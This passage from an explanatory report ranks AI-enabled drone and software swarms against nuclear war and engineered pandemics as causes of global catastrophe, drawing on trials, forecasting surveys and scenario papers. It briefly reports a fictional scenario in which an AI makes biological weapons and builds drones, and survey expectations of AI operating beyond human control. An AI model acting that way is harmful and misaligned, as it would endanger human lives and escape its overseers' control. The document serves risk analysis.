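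The trial is reassuring about beginners who used the models of mid-2025. It did not test newer models or experienced biologists, who could use AI's suggestions more effectively. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies were guarding against a possible danger, so their decisions do not contradict the trial.

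Written tests give a more worrying picture than laboratory work. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that they estimated the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving virology problems, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. At those rates, the chance over ten years would be about 3% or 14%.

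The experts expected AI to match the best virology teams only after 2030, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that later testing found it had already done so. Taken literally, their forecast should have risen to 1.5% immediately. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that increase, because AI models that did very well on written questions gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

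### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants separately estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war and disease. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October, and that both groups considered disease the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimates for the period to 2100 were 4% for nuclear war, 2.1% for AI and 1.8% for disease. AI experts put the risk from AI at 12%.

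The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI estimates are out of date. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as nearly 3%, but that was only the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

A more recent survey, supported by the Future of Life Institute, covered national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. The Institute for Security and Technology announced it in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2 September 2026), and the full results appear in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control, and 54% expected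 AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

None of these questions is specifically about drone swarms, and the one about ten million deaths covers every way AI might cause them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, divides risks into more categories, but one of them combines weapons development, cyberattacks and self-replication. An expert who rates that category highly may have a pandemic, a software swarm or something else in mind. One participant's top concern was overreliance on AI, which they described as a gradual erosion of human agency, followed by dangerous capabilities. That is only one person's opinion, but it shows that someone's main concern about AI need not be an attack.

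Forecasters also disagree about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey, some participants thought AI would be involved in so many disasters that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. If a false alarm from an AI system led to nuclear war, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of fears about AI catastrophe, treats AI and nuclear war as separate risks. Axios quotes him as calling an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

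### Where the routes combine

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) concludes, after workshops with more than 300 people, that the risk from AI spans multiple fields. The report treats risk as the product of three factors: the threat from people or systems that could do harm, the vulnerability of what they might attack, and the consequences if they succeed. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would more than triple (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). Swarms could contribute to such a combined increase in several ways.

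Maas and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek that attackers could use drone swarms to deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The attacker would still have to make or obtain those weapons, which is usually the hardest part. Drones would also do little to spread a disease that already passes easily between people, because infected travellers would carry it anyway. Maas and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely to reach a global scale, although this depends on what the drones carry.

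Robots could also enforce the result of another attack. *AI 2027* uses drones this way after a biological attack, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a fictional scenario in which an AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. At Aguirre's success rate, killing everybody alive today would take 16 billion drones. If a disease had left only 800,000 people alive, 1.6 million would be enough, though scattered survivors would be harder to find, which would lower the success rate. Similarly, after a gradual loss of human influence, a government that no longer needed workers or soldiers could use robots to put down anyone who tried to regain power.

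Drones could also start a nuclear war, which would take far fewer machines. Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russia's long-range bombers in June 2025. A year earlier, its drones had damaged a radar station at Armavir that watches for incoming nuclear missiles. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists a mass launch of drones across its border among the events that could justify a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack on its bombers, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia would have had much more reason to fire its missiles before losing them if it had thought the drones were preparing the way for an American nuclear attack.

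Maas and colleagues describe a similar danger at sea, where a country could mistake underwater drones following its nuclear submarines for the start of an attack, even though the drones might only be gathering information. A software swarm could cause the same kind of mistake by entering a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. In all these cases nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths, so the number of drones or AI agents would hardly affect the death toll.

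### Whether swarms deserve a higher or lower place

The best argument for ranking swarms higher is that people might be more willing to use them. A leader who launches nuclear weapons risks losing their country, and one who releases a disease may kill their own people. Drones could kill a chosen group, leave factories and houses standing, and stop on command. They don't require uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. An attacker can also start with ten drones, learn from the results, and return with a thousand. Each step could be too small to provoke a response, whereas even one small nuclear explosion would alarm the whole world.

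This argument is strongest for a government that wants to kill part of its own population. Nuclear weapons and contagious diseases are almost useless for that purpose because they would also kill the government's supporters. The usual alternative is to organise soldiers and militias, who may refuse.

Swarms arguably rank below other routes to catastrophe, partly because every additional death requires further work. The attacker must keep building, moving and launching drones while people hide and defenders learn. A country able to do this on several continents would probably have nuclear weapons or could build them. Control also limits the harm, because a commander who can stop the killing will probably do so once the enemy surrenders, while a disease or a nuclear winter continues whatever its creator wants.

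Based on the evidence, swarms rank below both nuclear war and engineered pandemics as a potential cause of deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe. This includes software swarms, unless they can keep infrastructure down for months in several regions or help to start a nuclear war. A gradual loss of human influence is harder to rank because it might cause no deaths. Robot swarms could rank above nuclear weapons and disease as a means of killing within one country, because a government could use them without destroying what it wanted to rule.
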